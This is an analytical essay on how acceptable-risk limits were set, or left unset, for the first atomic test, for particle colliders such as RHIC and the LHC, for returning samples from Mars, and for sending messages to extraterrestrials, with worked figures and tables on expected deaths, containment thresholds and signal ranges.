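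The three had compared energy lost with energy gained, and there is no rule for turning that ratio into a probability of disaster. Kent therefore finds it hard to see where Compton's figure came from. It appeared in a 1959 magazine interview by the novelist Pearl Buck, who reported Compton as saying that the calculated chance was slightly below his limit. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, a key figure in the wartime work, about the number. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had probably made it up "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large".

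Bethe was almost certainly right about the physics. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, physicists knew by the time of the first test that the atmosphere could not catch fire. Teller sounded slightly less sure in October 1945, when he wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risks had been greater at that test because the physicists were extrapolating further from known facts. In 1979 two physicists at Livermore calculated that the oceans would burn only if they held twenty times their actual share of heavy hydrogen and someone set off a 20-million-megaton bomb in them.

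Compton's figure is more interesting as a guide to how much risk he would accept. He never corrected Buck's account, and Kent infers that he thought a real risk of three in a million was about the limit. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that is about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton was weighing those deaths against a world war, and people running a collider can't make that comparison.

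Other physicists were less willing to take risks. In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate, worried that a planned underwater test might ignite the sea. He wrote to Bethe that the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider. He was mainly concerned that the public would turn against science if it later learned that scientists had been careless.

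### No limit at the colliders

No collider body fixed an acceptance threshold in advance. An early case involved the Bevalac, an accelerator at Berkeley that some physicists thought might create a superdense form of nuclear matter that would swallow the Earth. A committee met for a day and a half in January 1978 and agreed unanimously that the matter would not form, but it gave no probability or limit. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) reprints the one-page position paper on the question.

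The RHIC panel, Jaffe and colleagues, gave probabilities but wrote that they would not weigh the chance of a disaster against its severity. They relied on physical arguments that excluded a dangerous event "beyond any reasonable level of concern", without saying what level that was. CERN's reports on the LHC contain neither an overall probability of catastrophe nor a limit on what probability would be acceptable.

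If no limit is set in advance, the people who calculate a bound on the risk also decide afterwards whether it is small. This is how the RHIC panel came to call a bound of 1 in 10,000 comfortable. The Mars rules limit the chance of releasing a particle to one in a million, so an outsider can at least check whether a mission passes.

### Kent's case against the bounds

Kent tried to work out what the limit should have been. He asked only whether the cosmic-ray bounds were reassuring by themselves, as Dar and colleagues believed and the RHIC panel had at first suggested.

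He starts by treating each bound as if it were the true probability. Dar and colleagues' bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ then gives 120 expected deaths, and the panel's revised lunar bounds give between 0.12 and 60,000, depending on the assumptions.

Kent then has to show that 120 expected deaths are as bad as 120 certain ones. People are most likely to resist this premise, because 2 × 10⁻⁸ is about an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year, and few people worry about that. Kent relies on two standard assumptions in risk analysis. One is that sensible people dislike gambles, which is why they buy insurance even though the insurer expects to profit. The other is that the deaths of N people are at least N times as bad as one death. Together they imply that a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as certainly killing 120. To avoid this conclusion, you would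 have to think that each death matters less when everybody dies at once. That seems backwards, since extinction also prevents future generations from existing.

The remaining premise is that 120 certain deaths would be too many. Kent guesses that most people would set the limit below ten. If so, the bound alone does not justify switching the machine on. To call the risk negligible, a laboratory would need expected deaths well below one, which means a probability of catastrophe well below 1 in 6 billion. Only the strongest lunar bound is below 1 in 6 billion, and it still allows the equivalent of a one-in-eight chance of killing one person.

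The argument as a whole seems sound for the narrow claim it supports.

### Radiation rules and future lives

Kent also compared the bounds with British policy on burying radioactive waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required that the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people stay below 10⁻⁵ a year, and that operators keep reducing it until it was below 10⁻⁶. The accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people. Taking five as typical and scaling up to the world's population:

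10⁻⁶ × 5 ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

Dar and colleagues' bound comes to 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, about two million times too high.

This comparison is weaker than the argument about 120 deaths. The British figures limit the risk to each person in a small group, and RHIC easily meets that limit, since 2 × 10⁻⁹ is 500 times smaller than 10⁻⁶. Kent gets 10⁻¹⁵ only by reading the rule as a limit on expected deaths. On that reading, the whole world could accept only about one expected death every 200,000 years, which is thousands of times stricter than his own test of less than one death over RHIC's ten years. He claims only that relying on the bounds would be wildly inconsistent with "at least some established policy", which is fair.

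Counting future lives makes the limit stricter still. Kent supposes that ten billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, each for a century:

10¹⁰ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁷ lives

That is ten million times the present population in his round figures, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² a year. He calls the calculation crude and concedes that it is unclear who bears the loss if future people never exist. He finds some support in the British board's rule that people at any time in the future should be protected at least as well as people are now. But that rule covers people who will exist, so it does not show that preventing people from existing is a comparable harm.

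Limits this low are also hard to meet because the safety argument itself may be flawed. Suppose the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand. To meet a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year, the chance of disaster would have to be below 10⁻¹² a year even if the argument failed. No calculation can establish that by itself, so the laboratory would need strong reasons, before making the calculation, to think a disaster was extremely unlikely.

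### Replies to Kent

Alvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN group behind the bound, called the multiplication "absurd". That is fair if he meant only that 120 is not a forecast. If he meant that the number of people at risk is irrelevant, he would need another way to explain why a one-in-50-million chance of losing the Earth is worse than the same chance of losing a laboratory.

A better reply is that theory puts the true risk at zero. Kapusta, a nuclear theorist, contrasts RHIC with a lottery. Someone eventually wins a lottery, but RHIC might never destroy the Earth however long it ran. The small number describes our uncertainty about whether the laws of nature allow dangerous strangelets at all. This distinction is useful, but it does not change the decision much. If there is a one-in-50-million chance that the laws do allow them, and RHIC would then cause the disaster, expected deaths are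 still 120. The reply works only if theory makes the chance far smaller than the bound, in which case the reassurance comes from theory rather than from the bound.

Critics also objected that Kent counted harms and ignored benefits. Kent accepts this in part, because research at RHIC might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and the chance of that need not be small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. The research might also lead to something very harmful. But the argument about 120 deaths already includes the benefits, because the imaginary experiment that is certain to kill 120 people produces the same physics as the real one. And a laboratory that appeals to benefits is saying that the risk is worth taking, not that it is negligible.

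Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", by which a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might not kill everyone, so the limit would be around 10⁻⁹ a year. Dar and colleagues' main bound is about twice that. Kent objects that one danger does not excuse adding another. Nobody would let an industry kill 10,000 unwilling people a year just because everyone dies eventually and the deaths would hardly show in the statistics. Asteroid impacts may also be avoidable. The comparison is probably more useful for deciding which danger to work on first than for justifying a new one.

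The most practical worry about limits as strict as Kent's is that they would stop many activities besides colliders. Kent thought this worry premature until someone gave specific examples. For RHIC, he suggested more theoretical work and perhaps a cautious set of early experiments to test the physics before full operation. He accepted that some interesting experiments might be delayed or never happen.

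### Posner's cost-benefit analysis

Richard Posner, an American federal judge, did try to weigh the benefits in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a review of the book, goes through the figures. Posner counted six billion deaths, doubled them to allow for future people, and valued each life at $50,000:

12 × 10⁹ × $50,000 = $600 trillion

He put the chance of disaster at 10⁻⁷ a year, which he picked from between the two teams' bounds. At that probability, the risk cost $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years, discounted at 3%. He valued RHIC's benefits at $250 million a year, which left a net gain of $400 million after the cost of the machine. Subtracting the cost of the risk turned this into a loss of $100 million.

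Parson shows how easily the answer changes. The table uses his figures, except that the last row combines two of his alternatives.

| Chance of disaster a year | Value of a life | Cost of the risk | Net value of RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | – | None | +$400 million |
| 1 in 10 million (Posner) | $50,000 | $500 million | −$100 million |
| 1 in 500 million (CERN group's bound) | $50,000 | $10 million | +$390 million |
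| 1 in 500 million | $5 million | $1 billion | −$600 million |

The last row is roughly Kent's argument in dollars, with 120 expected deaths doubled to account for future people. Posner's $50,000 per life is unusually low. Economists usually valued a life in a rich country at a few million dollars, but he cut this a hundredfold for risks below one in a million, partly because people tend to ignore such small risks. Parson finds none of his reasons persuasive and points out that people often overestimate small risks that are unfamiliar or dreaded.

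The benefits are just as uncertain. If they were $200 million a year instead of $250 million, RHIC would not have been worth building even with no risk. Parson thinks the exercise is useful because it makes people ask what a collider is for, but expects the real decision to depend on how much they value caution relative to the pursuit of knowledge. That seems right for RHIC, where every row of the table depends on a bound or a guess.

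Kapusta reports that Posner also proposed a federal board that could forbid research posing an "undue risk to human survival". The word "undue" does not specify how much risk is acceptable, and the RHIC panel had not specified a limit either.

Posner's figures show how an upper limit can come to be treated as a forecast. A writer in The Harvard Crimson took the 1 in 10 million as the chance of disaster over a decade and concluded that "on average, we would expect RHIC to kill 60 people per year". The physics did not support that expectation, because the number began as an upper limit. The writer then asked Harvard's particle physicists whether Posner's calculations were right and reported a unanimous "no".

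### Why CERN stopped giving probabilities

Johnson argues that physicists learned from the trouble over RHIC to keep numbers out of the debate about the LHC. In 2007 CERN's chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, told the *New Yorker* that officials were instructed to say the probability was zero rather than very small. He worried that the public would misunderstand a phrase like "not identical to zero", which in quantum theory describes even the chance that a pen will fall through a table.

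In August 2008, the CERN theorist John Ellis gave his colleagues a talk on safety. One of them remarked that he had "very wisely" not used the word "probability", and Ellis replied, "Absolutely." The colleague reasoned, much as Kent had, that if the harm is enormous, critics can multiply it by any probability, however small, and make the collider look not worth the risk.

Ellis also said he had contacted Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had put the risk of an LHC disaster at no more than one in 50 million. Rees told him that he had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk. One in 50 million is also Dar and colleagues' upper limit on the risk from strangelets at RHIC, a different collider. If Rees took the number from there, Ellis had good reason to challenge its use for the LHC.

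Leaving out probabilities prevented mistakes like the one in the *Crimson*, and it suited the evidence, because the argument from white dwarfs does not produce a probability of disaster. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind that argument, once mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. But Johnson notes that this was the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived if the LHC could make dangerous black holes. It is not the chance that the LHC can make them, and it does not account for a possible mistake in the argument.

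Plain honesty about small chances does not reassure people much either. In 1999 the *Sunday Times* quoted the physicist John Nelson as saying that a disaster at RHIC was "astonishingly unlikely" but that he could not prove it would not happen. Kapusta doubted that this comforted anyone. (When he told the story at a conference dinner on the Danube, Nelson shouted from the other end of the boat that he had been misquoted.)

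As a result, CERN's assurances became stronger without any new evidence. Johnson traces the wording from Giddings and Mangano's "no risk of any significance whatsoever" to the safety group's "no conceivable danger" and then to the Scientific Policy Committee's "proof". The wording went from allowing for a small risk to ruling one out, though all three statements rely on the same calculation. No argument that might contain a mistake can justify an instruction to say "zero". Such an instruction also leaves outsiders with nothing to compare with the risks they accept elsewhere.

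CERN could have said it could not give a meaningful probability, explained why, and described what would have to be wrong for the collider to be dangerous. Its technical reports did much of this, but its officials' instructions did not. Kent wanted limits on acceptable risk agreed well before any risky experiment. He doubted everyone would settle on a single number such as 10⁻²⁰, but thought even a published range of carefully argued opinions would be better than leaving the choice to whichever scientists a laboratory happened to consult.

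## Keeping Mars samples contained until they are shown to be safe

The rules for Mars samples include the kind of limit that Kent wanted for colliders, one published well before anyone takes the risk. They also reverse the burden of proof from the collider cases, because the precautions apply even though nobody has shown that Mars has life or that Martian life could harm anything. In the 1990s a panel that NASA set up advised treating the samples as hazardous until proven otherwise, and the main reviews since have kept that presumption.

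### The reviews of 1997, 2009 and 2012

The National Research Council's *Mars Sample Return* (1997) judged the risk of large-scale effects to be low because, as far as anyone knows, microbes that enter a natural ecosystem generally don't change it much. But the consequences could be serious, so the report recommended caution until scientists knew enough about Mars to reduce the risk effectively to zero. If containment could not be confirmed on the way back to Earth, it advised sterilising the samples in space or not bringing them back.

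Under that last rule, a mission might spend years collecting rocks and then have to abandon them because a sensor had failed and nobody could tell whether the container leaked.

In 2009 the National Research Council updated these conclusions. New observations had strengthened scientists' belief that Mars once had habitable environments, SpaceNews reported. Its committee still considered large-scale disease very unlikely, partly because no known microbe from an extreme environment on Earth made people ill. The committee still wanted samples treated as hazardous until shown to be safe, and it wanted work on a high-security laboratory, like those that handle Ebola, to start earlier than the 1997 report had recommended.

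The European Space Agency (ESA) asked for separate advice in 2011. Twelve experts wrote the European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012), which explains why nobody can calculate the chance of harm. We don't know whether Mars has life, whether a given sample would contain any, or how that life would interact with life on Earth. The group could say that experts believed the risk was low, but it had no record of past cases to calculate a number from.

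It then considered four versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that society should act against a serious possible harm before scientists have settled the facts. The strictest forbids an activity unless its supporters can show that it presents no appreciable risk. Nobody can show that for Mars samples, so adopting this version would have meant cancelling the mission. The weakest requires only that uncertainty not automatically prevent regulation, and the group thought that neither the public nor politicians would accept a mission without firm controls. A third keeps an activity below the level at which harm has been observed, but nobody has observed such a level for Martian microbes. The group chose the fourth, which requires using the best available technology to reduce the risk.

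The reversed burden of proof is less strict than it sounds. Before bringing samples to Earth, a mission has to show that they will almost certainly stay contained. Nobody has to show that they are harmless until somebody wants to take them out of containment. This seems a sensible compromise, because engineers can test a container even though nobody knows whether there is an organism to test.

Until then, the group recommended handling the samples as if they contained Risk Group 4 pathogens, which spread easily, cause serious disease and usually have no effective treatment. Laboratories handle a newly discovered microbe the same way if it kills many of the people it infects.

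### Where the size limit came from

ESA's standard turns this advice into a numerical limit. *ESA Planetary Protection Requirements Compliance Verification Handbook* (Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich, 2026) states that the probability of releasing a single unsterilised Martian particle 0.01 micrometres (a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre) or more in diameter into the Earth's environment must be at most one in a million for the first 100 years after launch from Mars. "Particle" includes spacecraft hardware that has been in contact with Martian material.

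If engineers cannot meet the size limit without making a release more likely, ESA may tolerate the release of a single particle of up to 0.05 μm. The engineers would have to show that this was the smallest size they could achieve at reasonable cost, and independent experts would have to review the case.

The approach dates from 1999, when NASA's planetary protection officer, John Rummel, drafted a requirement to contain particles above a certain size. A gas-tight seal would have been much harder to build and monitor. Rummel chose 0.2 μm, the size laboratories used to filter microbes out of air or liquids. A workshop that year put the smallest plausible free-living cell at about 0.25 μm.

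By 2012 microbiologists had found smaller cells, including some that passed through a 0.1 μm filter. The European group also considered viruses and gene transfer agents, which are virus-like particles that carry genes from one microbe to another.

| Diameter (μm) | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | NASA's draft limit of 1999 |
| 0.12 | Narrowest free-living microbe the group listed |
| 0.05 | European fallback limit |
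| 0.03 | Smallest gene transfer agent |
| 0.017 | Smallest known virus |
| 0.01 | Main European limit |

The fallback limit should still contain any free-living microbe, but it could let out a small virus. The group was much less worried about viruses because a virus can reproduce only inside a host, so a Martian virus would have to be adapted to cells on Earth or arrive with a living Martian host. The group called this risk "almost negligible", yet it was the main reason for making the size limit twenty times smaller.

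That is very cautious, and engineers may reasonably ask whether it is worth the cost. NASA has examined the same question. In *Independent Scientific Review of Biological Assumptions and Planned Ultraviolet Treatment*, Nagaraja, Domagal-Goldman and colleagues (2024) considered whether Mars missions need to plan for viruses and similar agents, or only for organisms that can reproduce on their own.

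### Where one in a million came from

The probability has less science behind it than the size. According to the European Science Foundation, it comes from a 1973 notice in which American regulators treated a risk this small as "essentially zero". They apparently adopted the figure without consulting experts widely. It then spread to other fields and countries, although the foundation said it was "almost impossible to find a justification for it".

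It also limits different things in different places:

| Where regulators use one in a million | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Food from animals exposed to carcinogens (US) | One person's chance of cancer over a lifetime |
| General safety guidance (UK) | One person's chance of death each year |
| Sterilised surgical instruments | The chance that a living microbe remains on an item |
| Future nuclear reactors | The chance of a large radioactive release, per reactor each year |
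| Mars samples (ESA) | The chance of releasing a particle over 100 years |

The surgical and nuclear limits most resemble the Martian one, because they apply to an event that could lead to harm rather than to the harm itself. But the surgical limit does little to justify the Martian one, since the US Centers for Disease Control describes the choice of that surgical limit as "strictly arbitrary".

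Rummel chose the number in 1999 for practical reasons. The public and governments already accepted it elsewhere, and it was strict enough that engineers would have to work out what safety would cost. The 2012 group kept it because it matched international practice.

ESA's standard added the 100-year period. Spread evenly over a century, the limit is one in 100 million a year, a hundred times stricter than the target for a future reactor. The period matters because a spacecraft that has touched Martian dust can stay in orbit around the Sun after delivering its samples, and might eventually hit the Earth.

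### A limit on release, not on harm

The chance of a disaster is the product of two probabilities:

P(harm) = P(release) × P(harm if there is a release)

The European limit covers only P(release). The foundation describes one in a million as a reduction factor, which makes an unknown risk a million times smaller. It gives the example of Ulysses, a probe that carried plutonium when it launched in 1990. Reviewers calculated that an accident releasing the plutonium would raise a person's lifetime risk of cancer by at most 1.5 in a million. The foundation multiplied this by a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident:

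1.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁵ = 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹

Nobody can complete this calculation for Mars, because nobody knows the chance of harm after a release. Kent's method for the colliders at least shows how small it would have to be. If a release were certain to kill all eight billion people on Earth, a one-in-a-million chance of release would mean:

10⁻⁶ × 8 × 10⁹ = 8,000 expected deaths

To bring expected deaths below one, the chance that a released particle would kill everyone has to be below about 1 in 8,000.

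There are good reasons to think it is far lower. The particle would have to carry a living organism that could survive in Earth's warm, wet, oxygen-rich conditions, reproduce and spread. The organism would then have to cause disease or displace existing life. Human pathogens must grow at 37°C, while Mars rarely gets above 20°C. Most have also evolved alongside their hosts, which Martian microbes could not have done.

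The biologist Joshua Lederberg pointed out that a Martian parasite would not be adapted to us, but our immune systems might not recognise it either. He called this "a conceptual impasse". I don't think this makes the two possibilities equally likely, since a microbe needs many adaptations to cause disease, but it does mean nobody can put the risk at zero.

The case for safety therefore depends on containment, which engineers can analyse, and on a biological judgement that nobody can quantify. These two back each other up better than many of the collider arguments did, because a mistake about Martian biology would not make a container leak.

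### Checking a spacecraft against the limit

The 2012 group chose to limit releases partly because it thought engineers could calculate their probability. ESA's experience suggests that this calculation is harder than it sounds. In the joint mission with NASA, ESA was to provide an orbiter that would collect the sample container above Mars, carry it back and release it towards the Earth in a capsule. The orbiter would then steer away, and ESA had to show that it would not hit the Earth with Martian dust on board.

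Engineers mapped the sequences of failures that could cause this and used historical reliability data to estimate their probabilities. But Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich explain that the purpose of the analysis was to show whether the design had enough backup equipment and what to do if some of it failed. They say it was not really an attempt to quantify these events, because nobody has adequate failure rates for a new spacecraft. In practice, the one-in-a-million figure was closer to a design target than a measured probability.

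Argument error is a serious problem here too. The chance that engineers have overlooked a way for the spacecraft to fail is probably well above one in a million. ESA tried to allow for this in several ways:

- As a rule, a release had to require three independent failures. Some events, such as a collision with space debris, could not meet this rule, so engineers had to show that they were very unlikely or that the structure was strong enough.
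- An independent panel hired outside engineers to repeat the hazard analysis with a different method, designed for computer-controlled systems.
- The engineers assumed that every Martian particle on the orbiter was unsterilised, even after years of radiation in space.

The use of a second method is close to what Ord and colleagues recommend.

ESA's analysis covered only the orbiter. NASA was responsible for the capsule and for the samples after landing. The European Science Foundation thought a release would most likely come from human error or a deliberate act once the material was in a laboratory, a risk that a safer orbiter would not reduce. To illustrate a bad outcome, the foundation cited simulations of an undetected infection at a laboratory in Boston. With the SARS virus, 38% of the simulations led to at least one infection among the public, and 0.2% led to 1,000 or more.

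### Sterilising what stays outside the container

Martian dust on the outside of a container is a separate problem. *Biological safety in the context of backward planetary protection* (Craven, Winters and colleagues, 2021) reports on three workshops at which experts discussed how to sterilise it. The experts agreed to rely on methods that work on life on Earth, including heat, chemicals, ultraviolet light and low-heat plasma. They reasoned that Martian life would probably be based on carbon and water, and would at least depend on the same kinds of chemical bonds, which these methods can break.

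This is plausible, but it assumes something about organisms nobody has seen. The European Science Foundation had warned that life with a very different chemistry might be hard to detect and that sterilising it might be hard to guarantee. Laboratories usually check sterilisation by trying to grow any survivors, but most of Earth's own microbes don't grow in a laboratory.

*Biocidal Conditions in Low-Mars-Orbit Can Inactivate Bioburden on External Mars Spacecraft Surfaces* reports that conditions in a low orbit around Mars can inactivate microbes on a spacecraft's outer surfaces, and on dust, within a few Martian days. ESA's orbiter analysis did not account for effects like this, so its result was probably pessimistic in that respect.

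### The 2025 review

In 2023 ESA's safety panel decided that the 2012 study needed updating. Stoll presented the results of the new review in January 2026. The reviewers kept the one-in-a-million limit and both particle sizes, and advised ESA to reassess the sizes periodically as biology advances.

The review called one in a million "a practical convention", which fairly describes its history. It added that the public's view of acceptable risk may be changing after recent pandemics, and recommended new research on this. That research makes sense because, if the number rests on what people accept, ESA needs to know whether they still accept it.

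The reviewers also weakened one of the reassurances from 2009. They said that microbes from extreme environments are generally not very dangerous to people, but that some could threaten those with weak immune systems. They advised against assuming that such organisms are harmless.

They then considered the samples that NASA's Perseverance rover has been collecting. The rover cannot drill deep enough to reach material shielded from cosmic radiation, so it is very unlikely to have picked up living organisms. Harmful contamination from Martian dust is even less likely. The reviewers still did not recommend relaxing any precautions, because nobody could be sure that the samples were harmless.

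However, the review said that ESA should immediately re-evaluate the probability limit if scientists confirmed a biosignature (a sign that only life could have produced) before the samples came back. It added that ESA might then need more sterilisation and containment.

### Meteorites from Mars

Impacts on Mars knock rocks into space, and some land on Earth as meteorites, without any containment. *Is Searching for Martian Life a Priority for the Mars Community?* points out that if Mars has microbes, they have been reaching Earth this way for billions of years. Rocks are thought to travel from Mars to Earth about ten times more often than from Earth to Mars. On this view, a few more grams of Martian rock should make little difference.

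Like the simple cosmic-ray argument about black holes, the comparison with Martian meteorites is imperfect. A microbe in a meteorite has to survive the impact that ejects it, a journey that can last millions of years, and entry into Earth's atmosphere. A spacecraft would protect the samples and bring them to Earth in about two years, so some organisms might survive that trip that would not survive in a meteorite.

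We also do not know that every earlier arrival was harmless. The European Science Foundation notes that a past exchange of microbes could have affected evolution on both planets. Life on Earth has survived, so no arrival destroyed everything, but a disease that wiped out some species long ago might have left no trace we would recognise.

The meteorite argument is more attractive if microbes have travelled between the planets, but in that case life on Mars may be related to life on Earth. The foundation thought that a Martian organism would be most likely to cause disease if its biochemistry resembled ours, so a shared origin would make infection somewhat more plausible.

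*Is Searching for Martian Life a Priority for the Mars Community?* still supports keeping the containment rules, because nobody knows whether returned samples could be dangerous. In *Reply to Siqueira-Batista and Gómez*, mission planners Whetsel, Levine and colleagues (2025) also strongly endorse "assured containment" for unsterilised Martian material.

Regulators do accept the meteorite argument for some asteroids and other small bodies. ESA's standard lists six questions about such a body, one of which is whether meteorites have naturally brought equivalent material to Earth. A clear yes to that question is enough to exempt the mission from containment. For Mars, though, nobody has established that the meteorites are equivalent to the samples a mission would bring back.

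### How samples would leave containment

Scientists will eventually want to study the samples in ordinary laboratories. They could sterilise the samples first, but this might destroy some of what they want to study. The alternative is to show that a sample is safe. A team assembled by NASA and ESA proposed a way to do this, and *Mars sample return campaign* (McDonnell, Teece and colleagues, 2026) describes it in three steps.

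1. Scientists measure how much the material varies within and between sample tubes. This determines how many small portions, or subsamples, they need to test.

2. They compare the organic molecules in each subsample with an abiotic baseline, meaning the chemistry they would expect on Mars without life. Life on Earth builds large molecules from a fairly small set of parts, while non-living chemistry tends to produce a wider mixture. Teece, Beaty and colleagues (2025), in *The abiotic background as a central component*, developed this part of the protocol.

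3. If anything looks biological, they investigate whether it is ancient or recent, and whether it came from Mars or from contamination on Earth.

The team prefers instruments that read long molecules directly. The protocol avoids the usual methods of copying DNA before reading it, because they depend on the genetic material resembling ours and can amplify contamination from Earth. It also does not rely on trying to grow microbes, because failing to grow any would prove very little.

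Fossil chemistry would not keep a sample in containment, since long-dead organisms cannot reproduce. But signs of recent Martian life would trigger a "hold and review", in which the material would stay contained while experts decided what to do. The team could not identify a definitive way to tell whether Martian biochemistry was alive and able to reproduce, so a sample that contained it might never qualify for release without sterilisation.

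This protocol tests for life as a substitute for testing for danger. That is cautious because most Martian organisms would probably be harmless, but the protocol also assumes that Martian life would be based on carbon, which makes it less cautious.

### What a clean result can show

No laboratory can test every grain and still have a sample left to study, so the decision depends on statistics. Suppose scientists test n randomly chosen subsamples from a tube and find nothing. If a share p of the possible subsamples is contaminated, and the test never misses contamination, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

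(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If 30 subsamples all test clean, up to about 10% of the material could still be contaminated. With 300, the limit is about 1%. If the test detects contamination only half the time, these limits double.

To lower the limit to one in a million, scientists would need about three million clean subsamples. Perseverance's samples weigh roughly 10 to 25 grams each, according to McDonnell and colleagues. Each subsample would therefore have to weigh less than 10 millionths of a gram, and the tests would use up the whole sample.

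Clustering makes a clean result less reassuring. Microbes that live on rock often attach themselves to surfaces and grow in patches. If a million cells were spread evenly through a sample, almost any subsample would contain some. If the same cells were packed into a crack that made up 0.5% of the rock, the chance that 30 random subsamples would all miss them is:

0.995³⁰ ≈ 0.86

The 3/n limit would still be correct, since 0.5% is well below 10%, but the sample would contain a million microbes.

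Clustering causes a different problem if the subsamples are not random. If scientists take ten from each of three spots, and each spot is either entirely clean or entirely contaminated, they have only three independent results, and the upper limit rises from about 10% to 63%. The protocol therefore begins by studying how the material varies. Scientists can also look first where life would be most likely, but then the simple formula no longer applies.

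The team plans to use Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with a starting estimate based on what scientists already know. If they began with a 1 in 10,000 chance that a tube contains Martian life, and their tests would detect that life 95% of the time, a clean result would lower the chance to about 1 in 200,000. If they began at 1 in 100, the same result would lower it to about 1 in 2,000.

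In the first case, the tests reduce the probability by a factor of 20, but most of the reassurance comes from the starting estimate. This is reasonable because scientists know a lot about how hostile the Martian surface is. But it again relies on expert judgement, which the reversed burden of proof had made less important. Outsiders should therefore be able to examine the starting estimate as closely as the laboratory results.

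Scientists do not yet have a complete way to show that Mars samples are safe. *Mars Sample Return MSR mission Bayesian statistics for planetary protection* (Cressie, 2025) bases the number of subsamples on a risk tolerance chosen in advance, such as one in a million, and on three other quantities from the statistical design. In January 2026, NASA (2026) listed the statistics paper as a draft and said the protocol was awaiting feedback from other scientists. In May, McDonnell and colleagues still cited the statistical work as unpublished.

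### The missions that might bring samples back

NASA and ESA developed most of this work for a joint mission that no longer exists in its planned form. Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich call it the "former" campaign, and Perseverance's samples are still on Mars.

In September 2025 NASA announced that one of those samples, which Perseverance had collected the year before, came from a rock with a potential biosignature. The rock has small spots with minerals that microbes often produce on Earth but that can also form without life. The 2025 review calls for a re-evaluation if a biosignature is confirmed, and this one has not been. Confirmation may well require laboratories on Earth, in which case the re-evaluation could not be triggered until the sample had arrived. The rock is billions of years old, so any life that made the spots is probably long dead.

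China's Tianwen-3 may be the first mission to bring Martian samples back. Its plan includes drilling about two metres below the surface, where material is better protected from radiation. Drilling that deep helps the search for traces of life, but one of the main reassurances about Perseverance's samples, the lack of deep drilling, does not apply to Tianwen-3's.

Neither ESA's limit nor the protocol that McDonnell and colleagues describe binds China. An earlier framework from COSPAR could still help, since Kminek (2022) considers it suitable, with minor adjustments, for any Mars sample return mission. For samples from deeper underground, scientists would probably have to start with a higher estimate of the chance of life and test more subsamples before releasing anything.

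## Messages to extraterrestrials and the limits of voluntary declarations

Containment can't reduce the risk of messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) as it can with Martian samples, because nobody can recall a radio message. The arguments from natural precedent that physicists used for colliders help little more. The remaining dispute is over who should decide whether to transmit, and scientists have tried to settle it with voluntary declarations.

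### What people have sent

In November 1974, the Arecibo telescope beamed the first deliberate message to extraterrestrials at M13, a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. Frank Drake and Carl Sagan composed the message. The telescope collapsed in 2020 (Rosa-Aquino, 2024).

A planetary radar at Evpatoria in Crimea sent the three main later messages, all aimed at particular stars. Two, called Cosmic Call, were sent in 1999 and 2003, and the other, in 2001, included content from a group of Russian teenagers. Around 2013 a company called Lone Signal began sending messages from members of the public.

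Critics fear that a more advanced civilisation might exploit or destroy us, or might harm us simply because it did not care. Stephen Hawking compared such a meeting to Native Americans encountering Columbus. Bilder (2020), in *On the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence (SETI)*, a legal commentary, adds a milder worry, that contact could disrupt religions and cultures. (SETI is the search for signals from other civilisations, as opposed to sending them.)

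Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues (2012), in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, put the question into a formula. Leaving out a term for civilisations that die before a reply arrives, it is:

value of sending = p × M + other benefits − cost

Here p is the chance that someone detects the signal, and M is the average effect of their response on us, positive if it helps and negative if it harms. The chance of detection is in turn:

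p = (V ÷ volume of the galaxy) × N × f

V is the volume of space in which the signal is detectable, N is the number of civilisations in the galaxy, and f is the share of them with suitable telescopes. Humans control only V, which is why much of the debate is about whether a message increases it.

### Whether the Earth is already visible

People who favour sending messages argue that an advanced civilisation could already have noticed our television and radar signals, our city lights or the oxygen in our atmosphere. If so, they argue, a message would reveal nothing new and add no risk.

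Haqq-Misra and colleagues compared several signals, assuming an alien telescope with a square kilometre of collecting area. The volumes in the table account for how much of the sky each signal covers and how often the transmitter is on.

| Signal | Greatest range (light years) | Volume covered (Arecibo's radar = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones and broadband television | 0.03 | Under 10⁻¹¹ |
| Carrier wave of one television station | 50 | 0.03 |
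| Arecibo radar, narrow band | 200,000 | 1 |
| Evpatoria, narrow band | 20,000 | 0.0003 |
| Lone Signal | 1.5 | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |

The Evpatoria radar's signal reaches 400 times farther than a television station's but covers only a hundredth of the volume of space, because its beam is narrow and the transmitter is rarely on. A few short messages therefore hardly change the chance that extraterrestrials will detect us.

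For a star inside the beam, though, Arecibo's radar stands out (200,000 ÷ 50)², or 16 million, times more clearly than the television station at the same distance, because the clarity of a signal falls with the square of distance. A civilisation 1,000 light years away with this telescope would miss the television but could easily detect the radar, so the claim that a message adds nothing is false in its case.

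The long ranges in the table are for a pure tone, which carries almost no information. Spreading the same power over a wide band, as a rich message does, would cut Arecibo's range to less than 20 light years. Lone Signal's message would fade out well before the nearest star, which is 4.2 light years away. (The company paid for the study and asked for its transmitter to be included, so it can hardly have enjoyed that result.)

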